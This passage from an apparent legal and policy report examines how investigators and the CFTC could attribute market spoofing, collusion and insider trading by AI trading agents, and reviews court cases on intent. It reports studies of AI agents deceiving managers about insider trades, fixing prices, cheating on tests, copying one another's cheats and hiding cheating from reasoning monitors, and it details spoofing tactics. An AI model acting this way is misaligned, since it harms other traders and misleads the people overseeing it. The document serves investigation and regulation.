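| The AI agent learned it unforeseen | Training records, and what the developer knew at launch | Restore earlier versions to find when the tactic appeared |
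| Another party induced it | Everything the AI agent read, and other traders' orders | Remove the outside text or orders |

An agent's trading can have more than one cause. Its owner may have written "be aggressive", its developer may have set no limit on cancelled orders, and the agent may have found the tactic on a web page.

The two explanations that are hardest to tell apart are that the design made spoofing likely and that the AI agent learned to spoof without anyone foreseeing it, because both can leave the same orders and training records. They differ in what people could have expected before launch, so published experiments matter to an investigation even if they have nothing to do with the product. Once researchers have shown that a certain kind of training produces spoofing, a developer who uses that training has trouble arguing that the spoofing was unexpected.

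### What each kind of evidence can establish

Investigators start with the prompts because they are easy to read and often explain why the agent traded as it did. They include the owner's request and the standing instructions that a developer adds to every conversation, which the owner may never have seen.

For a learned strategy, the reward settings, meaning the formula that scored the program during training, take the place of the prompt. If the formula counted only profit after fees, cancelling a bid did not lower the program's score. Cline (2026), a lawyer at an AI company, urged the CFTC in a comment letter to look at the human decisions about the goal, the training environment, and the controls in place when the software went live. Cline also proposed that developers keep written reasons for including or leaving out safeguards against manipulation. Without such a record, an investigator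 may be unable to tell whether a developer left out a safeguard deliberately or by oversight.

Tool logs list what the AI agent did outside the model, such as searches, files opened and orders sent, and the results of each action. They are the best evidence of outside interference. If the AI agent bought an overpriced contract four seconds after opening a weather page, the investigator should find out what was on that page. The exchange's order messages show whether the order arrived as logged, how long it stayed open and what else the account was doing.

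Many language models also write out their reasoning before they act. A line such as "sellers will withdraw if I show size" would be striking evidence of how the AI agent decided on the trade, although the written reasoning may be incomplete or wrong.

Re-running the AI agent can test the resulting theory. The investigator restores the model, prompt, files and market data, runs the situation many times, then repeats the runs with one thing changed. Suppose the agent posts and cancels large bids in 40 of 100 runs. If that number barely changes when the investigator removes a suspicious web page, but falls to 2 when the investigator instead removes the owner's sentence "make the market look busy", the sentence is the likely cause.

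Rare conduct takes many attempts to reproduce. If an AI agent spoofs in 5% of runs, the chance of seeing no spoofing in *n* runs is 0.95ⁿ. An owner who re-runs the situation ten times therefore has a 60% chance of seeing no spoofing, so ten clean runs are weak evidence that the agent doesn't spoof. The chance falls to 36% with 20 runs, and it takes 59 runs to get it below 5%.

### Software that learned to manipulate for profit

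Trading software can learn to manipulate a market without being told to. *Learning Not to Spoof* (Byrd, 2023) used a simulated stock market of about 1,000 traders in which spoofing was profitable. Byrd first ran a hand-written spoofer and trained a second program to recognise its pattern of orders. Byrd then replaced the spoofer with a learning trader whose only goal was profit, and it learned to spoof on its own. When Byrd used the second program to discourage this, the trader stopped spoofing and still made money, though less than spoofing would have earned.

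That last result matters to the design explanation because a developer who left out a safeguard cannot easily argue that no workable one existed, at least where there are examples of the forbidden conduct to train a recogniser on.

*Spoofing and Manipulating* (Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas, 2024) uses a mathematical model of a market maker that leaves its decisions to a learning algorithm, and works out the conditions under which the algorithm will learn to manipulate the order book. It does so more often if the market maker is more willing to hold a risky position, so an ordinary-looking risk setting can be part of the explanation. The conditions can be checked against market data. Cartea's 2023 talk *Can Algorithms Learn to Manipulate the Order Book in Electronic Markets?* reported that Nasdaq's data met them, which means that an algorithm could learn to spoof there but doesn't show that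 any has.

In this model, manipulation arises only when ordinary actions follow one another in a particular sequence, so no single order is manipulative. An investigator who receives only the completed trades, or only a sample of the orders, could miss the manipulation.

A trader can also manipulate one market to profit in another. Shearer, Rauterberg and Wellman (2022), in *Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark*, simulated a trader with an outside holding whose value depended on a benchmark, a reference price calculated from trades in the market. The trader used either simple hand-written strategies or strategies produced by deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error. The manipulator did worse on its trades in the market but more than made up for it on the outside holding. The losers included anyone with the opposite stake in the benchmark.

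Some event contracts work in much the same way, paying out according to the price of oil or bitcoin at a set time. An AI agent that holds a bitcoin contract could lose $300 on trades that push the bitcoin price past the level at which the contract pays, then collect $2,000 on the contract. An investigator who looked only at the bitcoin trades would see a series of losses, so the records have to cover everything the AI agent could trade.

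A trading program can also learn to manipulate through words. In Byrd's later *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents* (2025), a trading program controlled a language model that posted to a simulated social media feed watched by other traders. The program learned to increase its profit by adjusting how positive or negative the posts were. This resembles the earlier example of the false post about a governor, except that nobody decided to mislead anyone.

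### When the learning trader is the victim

Cline cites a well-known spoofing experiment, *Spoofing the Limit Order Book* (Wang, Hoang and colleagues, 2021), as part of the evidence that trading software will discover manipulation. But the experiment supports a different explanation, that people program the software to manipulate, because the researchers wrote the spoofer's rules themselves. They tested how the spoofer affected other traders, some of which learned from the order book.

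Their market had either 28 or 65 ordinary traders. Some ignored the order book, while others used recent orders to estimate the chance that a bid or offer at each price would trade, then chose the price with the best expected gain. The spoofer kept a bid for 200 units just below the best bid. In the smaller market, the other bids usually totaled about 12 units, so the false bid was about 17 times as large, close to the ratio in the Senate example.

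The learning traders mistook the bid for real demand and raised their own prices. As a group, they lost an average of 184 points of trading gains in the smaller market and 238 in the larger one, while the traders who ignored the order book gained 19 and 40. The losses were modest, about 1% and 0.5% of the most that all traders together could have gained. When Wang and colleagues let traders change strategy in response to the spoofing, fewer learned from the order book, but many still did.

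An AI agent that suddenly pays too much may be reacting to false orders, which another trader placed intending to cancel them. The agent's own logs would show a sensible response to the visible bids. An investigator needs the other accounts' cancelled orders to identify the cause, and only the exchange can match those orders to names.

Gu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Effect of Liquidity on the Spoofability of Financial Markets*, extended this work to thinly traded markets. They simulated 24 ordinary traders, a market maker and a spoofer 40,000 times in each of nine settings. One version of the spoofer used reinforcement learning, but only to choose the price of its sell order. Gu and colleagues had fixed the false bid in advance, so this software did not discover spoofing either.

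Spoofing was much more profitable in the thin markets and did more harm to the traders who learned from the order book. The best plan was to sell at 10 price steps above the estimated value in the busiest market and at 140 in the thinnest. Speed also mattered less in thin markets. A spoofer that updated its orders about three times as often earned 34.5% more in the busiest market but only 12.6% more in the thinnest. A language-model agent that takes several seconds to react would be poorly suited to spoofing a busy futures market, but would be at less of a disadvantage in a quiet event contract.

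### Collusion without an agreement

Several AI agents can also harm a market together without their owners having met. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) put two learning programs into a simulated market as traders. Both had access to the asset's true value. Each would profit most in the short run by trading heavily on that information, but heavy trading moves the price and spoils the profit for both. Two human traders could agree to hold back, and Dou and colleagues tested whether the programs would do so without communicating.

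Each program kept a score for every order size in every situation. After each round, it updated the score for the order it had just placed:

new score = (1 − α) × old score + α × (profit + ρ × best score in the next situation)

Dou and colleagues set α, the weight on new experience, at 0.01 and ρ, the weight on future profits, at 0.95. The programs often tried random orders at first, then increasingly chose the order with the best score. Each experiment consisted of 1,000 sessions, and a session ended only once neither program had changed its strategy for a million rounds.

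In a market with few random trades, the programs' profits were about 10% above the competitive level, roughly three-quarters of the way from competition to a perfect cartel. The programs had learned to trade lightly while the price was stable and heavily after a sharp price move. Although neither program was aware of the other, each in effect punished the other for no longer trading lightly.

Profits were also high in a market with many random trades, but for a different reason. Suppose a large order usually does well but loses 1,000 once through bad luck. Leaving future profits aside, that loss lowers the order's score by about 10 points. The program then avoids large orders, so it doesn't get the later results that would correct the score. It does repeat an order that was lucky, so that order's score soon corrects itself. Both programs end up avoiding heavy trading, which lets both profit.

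Dou and colleagues separated the two causes by running the trained programs again and introducing an unexpected price shock. A spell of heavy trading after the shock pointed to learned punishment. An investigator with access to the AI agents could run the same test.

Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion means a secret agreement, and that the Wharton paper itself rules out any agreement, communication or intent. That is a fair objection to the word, but it does not change the measured effect, which was that prices reflected less of what the traders knew, at other people's expense. An investigator therefore cannot rule out this pattern by finding no messages between two owners, or conclude from the pattern that the owners agreed to anything.

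### What language models have done in markets

A language model can use a trick without discovering it over millions of rounds, because its training data describes spoofing, cartels and insider trading. In the best-known test, in November 2023, Apollo Research, a British firm that tests AI systems, had GPT-4 play a stock trader at a struggling company. A colleague passed on a tip about an unannounced merger, and the model had been told that management disapproved of insider trading. In about three-quarters of runs it bought the shares anyway, and it usually gave its manager a false reason. The rate fell, but not to zero, when the researchers reduced the pressure or explicitly forbade insider trading.

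Newer models have a mixed record. In 2025 Apollo ran the same scenario with Meta's Llama 3.3, which also concealed insider trading in some runs. In February 2026 the testing company Andon Labs reported on Claude Opus 4.6, which it had told to do whatever it took to maximise the bank balance of a simulated vending-machine business. The model persuaded competing AI agents to fix prices, and it promised a customer a refund that it didn't send. But a later Claude model, Opus 5.5, refused to cheat in every case in a large experiment on AI agents working in teams. None of these tests shows how often the models on sale in late 2026 would trade on inside information, and the GPT-4 figure should not be used as an estimate.

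The Andon Labs result also shows how explanations can overlap. Nobody told the model to fix prices, but its instructions included "whatever it takes", and an owner who writes that has done more than ask for a profit.

Smaller differences in wording can also affect what an agent does. In a 2024 study by the economists Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer, language models setting prices for competing sellers settled above the competitive level without being told to collude, and innocuous-looking changes to the prompt affected how far above. In a 2025 simulated stock market built by the finance professor Alejandro Lopez-Lira, language models generally kept to the strategy in their prompts, whether that was looking for bargains, following trends or making markets. An investigator should keep the exact prompt, because a summary may leave out a phrase that affected the agent's trading.

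### How cheating spreads between AI agents

Owners increasingly run AI agents in teams that share files and messages, so bad ideas can spread from one AI agent to another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents. The AI agents worked on programming problems that each had one faulty visible test. The instructions forbade writing code to pass the faulty test, so doing this counted as cheating. An honest AI agent could instead submit correct code that failed the test, or report the fault.

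When the AI agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, 33% cheated in the first round, before seeing any teammate's work. Vaid traced the increase to one sentence in the team instructions, which said the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. When Vaid gave that sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated, and when he removed it from the team instructions, 4 of 68 team members did. The sentence contained no instruction to cheat, and a person reading the instructions afterwards could easily overlook it.

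Seeing other AI agents' work had a larger effect. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw one of these cheats still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

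Honest warnings reduced cheating if they came early. When AI agents could see one cheater and had no warning, 61 of 80 cheated. That number fell to 12 with one warning and to 2 with two warnings. Once the system had accepted a cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

Most of these experiments used one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and the results varied a lot between models. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. The tasks also differed from trading in that no honest solution could pass the test, whereas a trading agent can always decline to trade.

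Cheating has also spread outside such controlled tests. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a group of AI agents working on mathematical proofs. One found a way to make an unproven claim trivially true by changing what the theorem's symbols meant. The platform automatically saved accepted proofs to a shared library, where other agents found the trick and reused it. Before long the group had "solved" all 34 remaining problems.

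It is harder to establish cause in incidents involving several AI agents. In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI security test shared attack methods through a message board that they were not supposed to have. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* notes that the agents would probably not have found the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. The board may have spread the cheating, or it may have brought together agents that were cheating anyway.

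A trading team's shared file might list recent strategies ranked by profit. If one AI agent makes $120 by spoofing and the file records it as a success, other agents may copy the method. The investigator then has to find the first agent to use it and whoever decided that profit alone would count as success.

### From a simulation to a live event contract

These experiments show that a profit goal alone can produce manipulation, but not how often this happens on Kalshi or any other exchange. Several of their assumptions also fit event contracts poorly.

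In the market that Wang and colleagues simulated, ordinary traders bought or sold one unit at a time and the spoofer reacted instantly, so nobody could trade against its false bid. On Kalshi, anyone with enough money could trade against such a bid. The simulation also had no trading fees, which would have taken more than half of the gain in the Senate example. A program that trains without fees may learn a tactic that loses money in a real market.

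The other traders differ as well. Professional market makers may ignore a suspicious bid or exploit it, while retail customers may follow it. Nobody outside the exchange knows the mix of traders in a given contract, and that mix can change within minutes when news breaks.

Time is an even bigger obstacle to the kind of collusion that Dou and colleagues found. Their programs needed between 20 million and 50 billion rounds to settle on a strategy. At one round per second, that would take between 231 days and almost 1,600 years, and a contract on a particular Senate vote exists only once. A learning trader of this type could not learn to collude from one contract. It would have to learn beforehand, most likely in a simulator, so the evidence would be in the developer's training records and not in the owner's account. Language models are different, since a single page of text can be enough to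 change what they do.

However, spoofing may be more profitable in event contracts because many of them trade very little, and Gu and colleagues found spoofing most profitable in thin markets. A simulation would therefore be most useful in a real case if it were built for that case, with the actual AI agent, the contract's recorded order book, the exchange's fees and a range of assumptions about the other traders. If the AI agent spoofs under all of those assumptions, that result is much more informative about the case than any published average.

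### What an investigator may be unable to reconstruct

The model the agent used may no longer be available. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 from developers in July 2025, less than five months after releasing it to them, and an event contract can stay open for longer than that. A company may still have a model it has withdrawn, and Anthropic promised in November 2025 to keep the models it has released publicly for as long as the company exists. But an outsider would still need the company to run the old model.

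Re-running the agent on a different model, even the original's successor, may reveal little about the original, because models can trade very differently under the same instructions. In a contest in late 2025, the research company Nof1 gave six language models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrency derivatives with real money, using the same instructions and data. One gained about 22% and another lost more than 60%.

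Even the right model can give a different answer each time, because language models normally choose their words partly at random. Answers can vary even with the randomness turned off. In September 2025 the company Thinking Machines Lab sent the same request to a model 1,000 times with the randomness off and got 80 different answers. They differed because the server grouped requests differently depending on how busy it was, which slightly changed the arithmetic. After the company rewrote that part of the software, all 1,000 answers were identical. An owner who runs a model on their own computer can therefore make its answers repeatable, but a customer of an online service usually can't.

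The AI agent's memory also affects the result. After seeing a cheat accepted, 70% of AI agents in Vaid's experiments cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation. When a new AI agent took over with only the first one's notes, the rate was 39%, not much above the 32% for those that started without seeing a cheat. A re-run from saved notes could therefore fail to reproduce conduct that depended on the full conversation.

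An investigator can re-run the AI agent but cannot repeat the market it traded in. Once the agent places a different order in the re-run, the recorded reactions of other traders no longer apply, and the investigator has to guess what they would have done.

Other companies hold much of the evidence. The model provider has the requests and answers, a hosting company may have the tool logs, and the exchange has the order messages. OpenAI has normally kept developers' requests for up to 30 days to check for abuse, so they may already be deleted if a dispute begins when a contract settles three months later. Some providers also give customers only a summary of the model's reasoning. The owner's copies may be the only records left, apart from those that exchanges and brokers must keep by law. They should include the exact model version, the full prompts, every page and message that the AI agent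 read, and an order number that matches the exchange's.

An AI agent's written reasoning can mislead even when the record of it is complete. In 2025 Anthropic researchers added hints to test questions and checked whether models that used a hint mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of those cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Training can make this worse. OpenAI researchers found the same year that when they penalised a model for writing about cheating, it kept cheating but stopped writing about it.

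Vaid's experiments show how a stated reason can be true but incomplete. AI agents that copied a cheat often wrote that the system had accepted it before. When Vaid deleted the "accepted" labels and nothing else, the number that cheated fell only from 81 of 84 to 74. The labels mattered, but seeing code that worked probably mattered too. An investigator who relied on the written reasoning would have found only one of these causes.

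Researchers can sometimes look inside the model instead. In its 2025 work, Apollo trained a detector on Llama 3.3's internal activity. The detector caught at least 95% of deceptive answers and wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary conversations. The method requires access to that internal activity, which the public has for Llama but not for the leading commercial models. The detector can indicate only that an answer was deceptive, so investigators would still need a re-run to find out whether the deception came from the owner's prompt, the training or a stranger's web page.

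## Proving a state of mind when no human chose the trade

No US court appears to have decided whether the owner of a learning AI agent intended a trade that the software chose. In cases involving fixed algorithms, courts have found intent by asking why someone built the program to behave as it did. That method depends on a person having chosen the tactic, which may not be the case when an AI agent spoofs.

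### The decoy program in *United States v. Coscia*

In November 2015 Michael Coscia, a New Jersey futures trader, became the first person convicted of criminal spoofing, after a jury trial in Chicago. He had asked a programmer, Jeremiah Park, to write two trading programs, which Coscia ran for about ten weeks from August 2011.

*USA v. Michael Coscia* (2017), the appeal opinion by Judge Kenneth Ripple, describes one cycle in copper futures. Coscia's software offered five contracts for sale slightly above the market price, then posted large bids at three rising prices just below that offer. The bids looked like a surge of demand, and another trader bought the five contracts. The software then did the reverse: it bid for five contracts one price step lower, posted offers to sell 184, bought its five and cancelled the rest. The cycle took about two-thirds of a second. The software repeated it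 tens of thousands of times, placed more than 450,000 large orders and made $1.4 million.

Park told the jury that Coscia had wanted the software to act "like a decoy" and to "pump" the market. The software cancelled the large orders if a set time passed, usually milliseconds, if the small order filled completely, or if a large order began to fill. The last condition is the hardest to explain innocently, because a trader who wants to buy does not withdraw as soon as someone agrees to sell. When the CFTC asked Coscia why only the large orders had this feature, he replied, "That's just how it was programmed." Law360's *7th Circ. Spoofing Decision Buoys Gov't Crackdown* (2017) reports that, at the appeal hearing, Ripple pointed to Park's testimony as critical to showing Coscia's intent.

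The trading records supported Park's account.

| Measure | Coscia's large orders | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Share filled on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange | 0.08% | 35.61% of his small orders |
| Share filled on the Intercontinental Exchange | 0.5% | About 52% of his small orders |
| Share left open for more than a second | 0.57% | 65% for other high-speed traders |

On the Chicago exchange, then, a small order was about 445 times as likely to trade as a large one.

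Coscia argued on appeal that high-speed traders cancel 98% of their orders and that he was no different. The court answered that the crime depends on what the trader intends when placing the order. A trader who places a stop-loss order intends to sell if the price falls to a set level, but Coscia never intended his large orders to trade at all. The court held that a jury could infer this from the evidence as a whole, even if no single piece proved it. It upheld his conviction and three-year prison sentence.

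Coscia formed his intent when he commissioned the software, and the court applied that intent to all 450,000 orders that followed, even though he chose none of them individually. An owner therefore cannot escape a spoofing charge just because the software placed the orders later and on its own.

### Inferring intent without a programmer's testimony

The CFTC had reached the same conclusion about Coscia two years before the trial. Its 2013 order against him and his company, *In the Matter of Panther Energy Trading LLC and Michael J. Coscia*, cites no emails or messages. The CFTC inferred intent from the software, which Coscia and Panther had designed to cancel orders before they were filled. They paid a $1.4 million penalty, gave up the same amount in profits and accepted a one-year trading ban. They settled without admitting anything, so no judge tested the CFTC's reasoning at that stage.

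Clifford Chance's *U.S. Court Determines That Circumstantial Evidence Can Prove Manual "Spoofing"* (2016) points out that the CFTC could not rely on the design of an algorithm in its case against Igor Oystacher, a Chicago trader, because he had placed his orders by hand. The CFTC accused him of entering more than 5,000 orders that he meant to cancel, across five markets. According to the agency, he would post large bids, then place a sell order using a function called "avoid orders that cross", which cancelled his bids within five milliseconds. He then sold to traders who had followed his bids and had no time to react.

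After an eight-day hearing in *U.S. Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Oystacher* in 2016, Judge Amy St. Eve refused to ban Igor Oystacher from the markets before trial but restricted his trading. His expert had argued that the CFTC's analysis suffered from selection bias, but according to the Jim Hamilton blog's *Alleged spoofer escapes injunction* (2016), the judge was satisfied with the reply from the agency's expert. In a later ruling, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois rejected the objection that the CFTC had no direct evidence of intent, and quoted a precedent that circumstantial evidence is "just as probative". Oystacher and his company agreed in December 2016 to pay $2.5 million, according to the CFTC's *Federal Court Orders Chicago Trader Igor B. Oystacher and 3Red Trading LLC* (2016).

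Prosecutors can prove spoofing from the orders alone if a person placed them. In *CFTC v. Oystacher*, the pattern of cancelled bids was evidence of Oystacher's intent because he chose it. If a learning AI agent produces the same pattern, it is evidence of how the software behaves, and the CFTC still has to connect that behaviour to what a human wanted or knew.

### Singapore's rule about the programmer's knowledge

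The most developed judicial answer comes from a contract dispute, *Quoine v. B2C2*, which the Singapore Court of Appeal decided in 2020. On 19 April 2017, Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange was running with some systems that Quoine had failed to update, and its order book nearly emptied. The exchange's software then forced two customers who had traded with borrowed money to buy the cryptocurrency ether at the best available price. The only offers came from B2C2, a trading firm whose software was offering to sell at about 10 bitcoin per ether, roughly 250 times the going rate. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

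Quoine argued that the trades were a mistake and that B2C2 must have known it. But both sides had traded through software, and nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades until the morning. The trial judge had contrasted trading software with a kitchen blender. To learn why a blender is running, we ask the person who switched it on, but trading software does what its programmer set it up to do. The judge therefore asked what B2C2's programmer, Maxime Boonen, knew when he wrote the code.

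The Court of Appeal agreed but extended the period. WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal Clarifies Application of Unilateral Mistake in Algorithmic Trading* explains that the court considered knowledge from the time of programming until the contract was made. It included knowledge acquired by "the person running the algorithm", because that person might discover a mistake and leave the software on to profit from it. It would have been enough if Boonen had known that only a mistaken trader would ever accept his price and had set it to exploit that, even if he had not foreseen the exact mistake. The court found that he had set the price mainly to protect his firm in abnormal conditions, so B2C2 won.

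This approach relies on the software being deterministic, so that the same input always produces the same output. A court can then work backwards from the trade to the line of code, and from the code to its author's reasons. With a learned strategy, the search ends at a reward formula whose author may have thought only about profit. With a language-model agent there may be several authors, but the engineers who trained the model had never heard of the Senate contract, and the owner who mentioned the contract knew nothing about the tactic. The trial judge foresaw some of this and warned that the law would have to develop for software with "a mind of its own".

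The part about the person running the software applies much better to AI agents. If an owner learns what the agent has been doing and leaves it on, a court can examine what the owner knew, however the program is designed.

Jonathan Mance, a former UK Supreme Court judge who sat on the appeal, dissented. He would have asked what any reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the circumstances. Boonen's email the next morning had the subject line "Major Quoine database breakdown". Mance's test works for any AI because it does not require anyone to have known anything at the time. But he proposed it for deciding whether B2C2 should keep a windfall. A CFTC penalty is a punishment, and it is harder to justify punishing someone based on what a hypothetical trader would have thought.

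### The four explanations for a harmful trade

What the CFTC can prove in the Senate vote example depends on which of the four explanations for the AI agent's false bids is true.

| Explanation | Spoofing, which requires intent to cancel | Rule 180.1, where recklessness is enough |
|---|---|---|
| The owner instructed it | Provable, as in *Coscia* | Provable |
| The design made it likely | Provable only against someone who knew of the tactic and wanted it used | Provable against someone who knew of the danger or could hardly have missed it |
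| The AI agent learned it unforeseen | Not provable for trades made before anyone noticed | Not provable until someone had good reason to suspect it |
| Another party induced it | Provable against the outsider who wanted the false bids | The same, and possibly against an owner who ignored a known attack |

A vague instruction can still be useful evidence. "Make the market look busy" might mean posting genuine bids at many prices. But if the AI agent then cancels 99% of its large bids and the owner praises the results, a jury could easily conclude that the owner meant fake bids.

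In a company, the knowledge may be split between people. An engineer may have seen the software spoof in a simulator without knowing that a colleague, who never saw the test, had connected it to a live account. In securities fraud cases, courts disagree about whether to combine what several employees knew. In *Southland v. INSpire* (2004), a federal appeals court in New Orleans looked for one responsible official with the guilty state of mind. Under that approach, the company could escape liability even though the two employees would have prevented the trades by sharing what they knew.

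### What an owner must have known to be reckless

The CFTC adopted Rule 180.1 in *Prohibition on the Employment, or Attempted Employment, of Manipulative and Deceptive Devices* (2011). It modelled the rule on the SEC's Rule 10b-5, the main anti-fraud rule for shares, and accepted recklessness as a sufficient state of mind, as courts do under Rule 10b-5, according to WilmerHale's *The Commodity Futures Trading Commission Issues Sweeping New Rules to Prohibit Fraud* (2011). Under *Sundstrand v. Sun Chemical* (1977), a leading Rule 10b-5 case, recklessness requires a danger of misleading other traders that the defendant knew about or that was so obvious the defendant must have been aware of it.

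To have the required state of mind, an owner must know that the AI agent may post bids it will not honour, or have overlooked a glaring risk of this. The owner does not need to know that spoofing is illegal or which contract the agent will trade next.

A customer who tells a language-model agent to trade the Fed contracts carefully with $2,000 has no reason to expect it to spoof. The published experiments in which profit-seeking software learned to spoof hardly change this, because few private customers have heard of them. They matter more for a professional firm that trains its own software to maximise profit. If the firm's own tests produced spoofing, the firm knew its software could do it.

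An AI agent that rarely spoofs in testing may still spoof often in live trading. If it spoofs in 5% of test runs and the live version meets 200 similar situations a day, the firm should expect about ten episodes of spoofing daily. A firm that launches the agent after seeing that test result cannot plausibly say that the spoofing surprised it.

### Leaving the AI agent running after a warning

Suppose Kalshi writes to the owner of an AI agent on Tuesday, saying that the agent cancelled 98% of its large bids within two seconds while most of its small sell orders traded, and asks for an explanation. The owner reads the message, sees that the account is up $900 and does nothing until Friday.

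The owner's conduct is very likely reckless from Tuesday onward. The warning described the dangerous conduct and came from someone with the order records, and the owner could have stopped the trading by cancelling a key. Monday's trades are different because a later warning does not show what the owner knew then.

Not every warning makes it reckless to keep the software running. A line in an app's terms that "AI can make mistakes" does not alert the owner to false bids. A technical alert about "elevated order-to-trade ratios" might be enough for a trading firm but mean little to a dentist who trades at weekends. If the message arrives at 2 a.m. and the owner stops the software at breakfast, it is hard to call the owner reckless for the hours in between.

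Many owners will respond to a spoofing episode by adding "do not spoof" to the AI agent's instructions and letting it continue trading. The instruction is evidence of good faith, but weak evidence if the owner never checked whether it worked. If the owner was also watching the orders, the CFTC would struggle to call the next episode reckless. In Apollo's test, an outright ban did not fully stop GPT-4's insider trading, and the model usually lied about it, so asking the AI agent whether it has been spoofing is a poor check.

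By Friday, the CFTC might be able to prove intent as well as recklessness. Coscia was liable because he knew how his software treated its large orders and used it for that purpose. An owner who now knows that the bids are false, and keeps the software on because the bids are profitable, is in nearly the same position. An owner who turns off the alerts to avoid reading them may be wilfully blind, which courts treat as knowledge.

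### Whether recklessness can stand in for intent

The CFTC also has to show fraud. In *Coscia*, a spoofing case, the court found the scheme deceitful "because, at the time he placed the large orders, he intended to cancel". If no human intended to cancel the AI agent's bids, the agent's owner could argue that there was no deceit to be reckless about.

The better answer is that a bid misleads other traders if the software that placed it will never let it trade, no matter who decided that. Investigators can test this by re-running the AI agent and checking whether it withdraws the bid when someone tries to sell to it. The federal appeals court in Chicago continued to treat spoofing as fraud in *United States v. Smith* (2025), where, according to Quinn Emanuel's *Seventh Circuit Holds Spoofing Is Fraud*, it rejected three former JPMorgan traders' argument that their false orders had not misrepresented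 an essential part of the bargain. But the government accused those traders of acting on purpose, so the decision does not settle cases in which nobody acted on purpose.

Defendants would also point to the wording of the CEA, in which Congress made "reckless disregard" enough for disrupting the close of trading but required "intent" for spoofing in the next line. A court might refuse to let the CFTC use Rule 180.1 to punish reckless conduct that the spoofing provision doesn't cover. The CFTC would reply that the rule and the spoofing provision overlap and that it charged Oystacher under both.

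The objection is strongest if the AI agent's orders were genuine and raised the price only because the market was thin. The Clifford Chance lawyers Yeres and Houck argue that recklessness should not be enough to punish genuine open-market trades, for which the law had always required specific intent to distort the price. Mondaq's *Tracking the Expansion of CFTC's Manipulation Rule* defends a broader power, because large trades can disrupt prices at any time of day. For event contracts, Yeres and Houck have the better argument, because almost any sizeable genuine order moves the price.

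### The "intent gap" and three doctrines that may not fill it

In the March 2026 letter to the CFTC, Cline argues that software can carry out a manipulative strategy without any person having a guilty state of mind when the harm occurs. Cline calls this the "intent gap" and considers three existing doctrines that might fill it.

Wilful blindness applies to people who avoid confirming what they suspect. Cline objects that an engineer who picks a profit goal may never have suspected manipulation, which is true of many engineers before launch. But Cline overstates the test by requiring a belief that wrongdoing was "substantially certain". *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), the Supreme Court case Cline cites, requires a belief that there is a "high probability" of wrongdoing and deliberate steps to avoid finding out. An owner who has received a specific warning may well meet that lower bar.

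Cline argues that employer liability does not make a company liable for an AI agent's trades, because the agent is not an employee. The company can still be liable through the human employees who built and supervised the agent, but only if one of them had the guilty state of mind.

The third doctrine is control-person liability, which requires that the controlling person "did not act in good faith or knowingly induced" the violation. Lack of good faith is easier to prove. In *Monieson v. CFTC* (1993), the federal appeals court in Chicago treated a failure to supervise adequately as a lack of good faith. Cline focuses on "knowingly induced" and concludes that the CFTC must again prove intent. That conclusion holds only because the doctrine requires a controlled person who committed the violation, and software cannot be that person.

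### Upstream scienter

Cline's solution is to look for the guilty state of mind earlier, or "upstream", where people made decisions. Under the proposal, the CFTC would examine three stages:

- **Design.** Did the developer reward profit alone and leave out any penalty for manipulation?
- **Training.** Did the simulated market reward placing and cancelling large orders?
- **Deployment.** Did someone put the software on a live market without monitoring or a way to stop it?

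Courts already consider design decisions made before the trade to some extent, since the decisive evidence in *Coscia* and *Panther* concerned design. The existing recklessness rule also covers many of Cline's examples, such as a developer who sees spoofing in a simulator and launches anyway, or an owner who ignores a clear warning. In these cases, upstream scienter is more a useful checklist for investigators than a new legal theory.

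A foreseeability standard would change the law for a developer who did not foresee the manipulation but should have. Cline argues that the CEA already allows such a standard, because its ban on any "manipulative or deceptive device or contrivance" is broad enough to include an AI system that "foreseeably produces manipulative outcomes". Software can be a device in the ordinary sense, but the Supreme Court read the same words in securities law more narrowly in *Ernst & Ernst v. Hochfelder* (1976), where investors had sued accountants for a careless audit. The Court held that carelessness was not enough, partly because "manipulative", "device" and "contrivance" suggest deliberate wrongdoing. Congress copied those words into the CEA in 2010, when their meaning had been settled for decades. The CFTC could not easily change that meaning by regulation, since under *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024)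 courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute.

Foreseeability is also the ordinary test for negligence. The more generally a court describes the harm, the more the test would cover. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article about personal injuries caused by AI agents, argues that developers should not escape liability because the exact chain of events was novel or obscure. That makes sense for injuries, but in trading it could mean that anyone who trains software for profit can foresee manipulation, because researchers have published examples of it. An owner whose AI agent happened to manipulate a market would then be guilty of fraud, even though the owner was at most careless.

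Cline could avoid this problem by replacing "foreseeable" with "foreseen or obvious". The proposal would then fit Rule 180.1, but it would no longer reach the developer who honestly noticed nothing, leaving open the part of the intent gap that troubles Cline most.

### Objective standards for software without intentions

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) propose that the law presume an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions, rather than look for a guilty mind. If an offence requires a human to have acted purposely, knowingly or recklessly, they would instead ask whether the people who designed, maintained and used the program took reasonable care. They argue that people should not owe less care because they used an AI program in place of a human.

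They argue that the law requires proof of a person's actual state of mind mainly to protect liberty. For example, a speaker who fears punishment for an honest error may say nothing, so the law tolerates some harmful speech. An AI program has no liberty to protect and cannot be frightened into silence.

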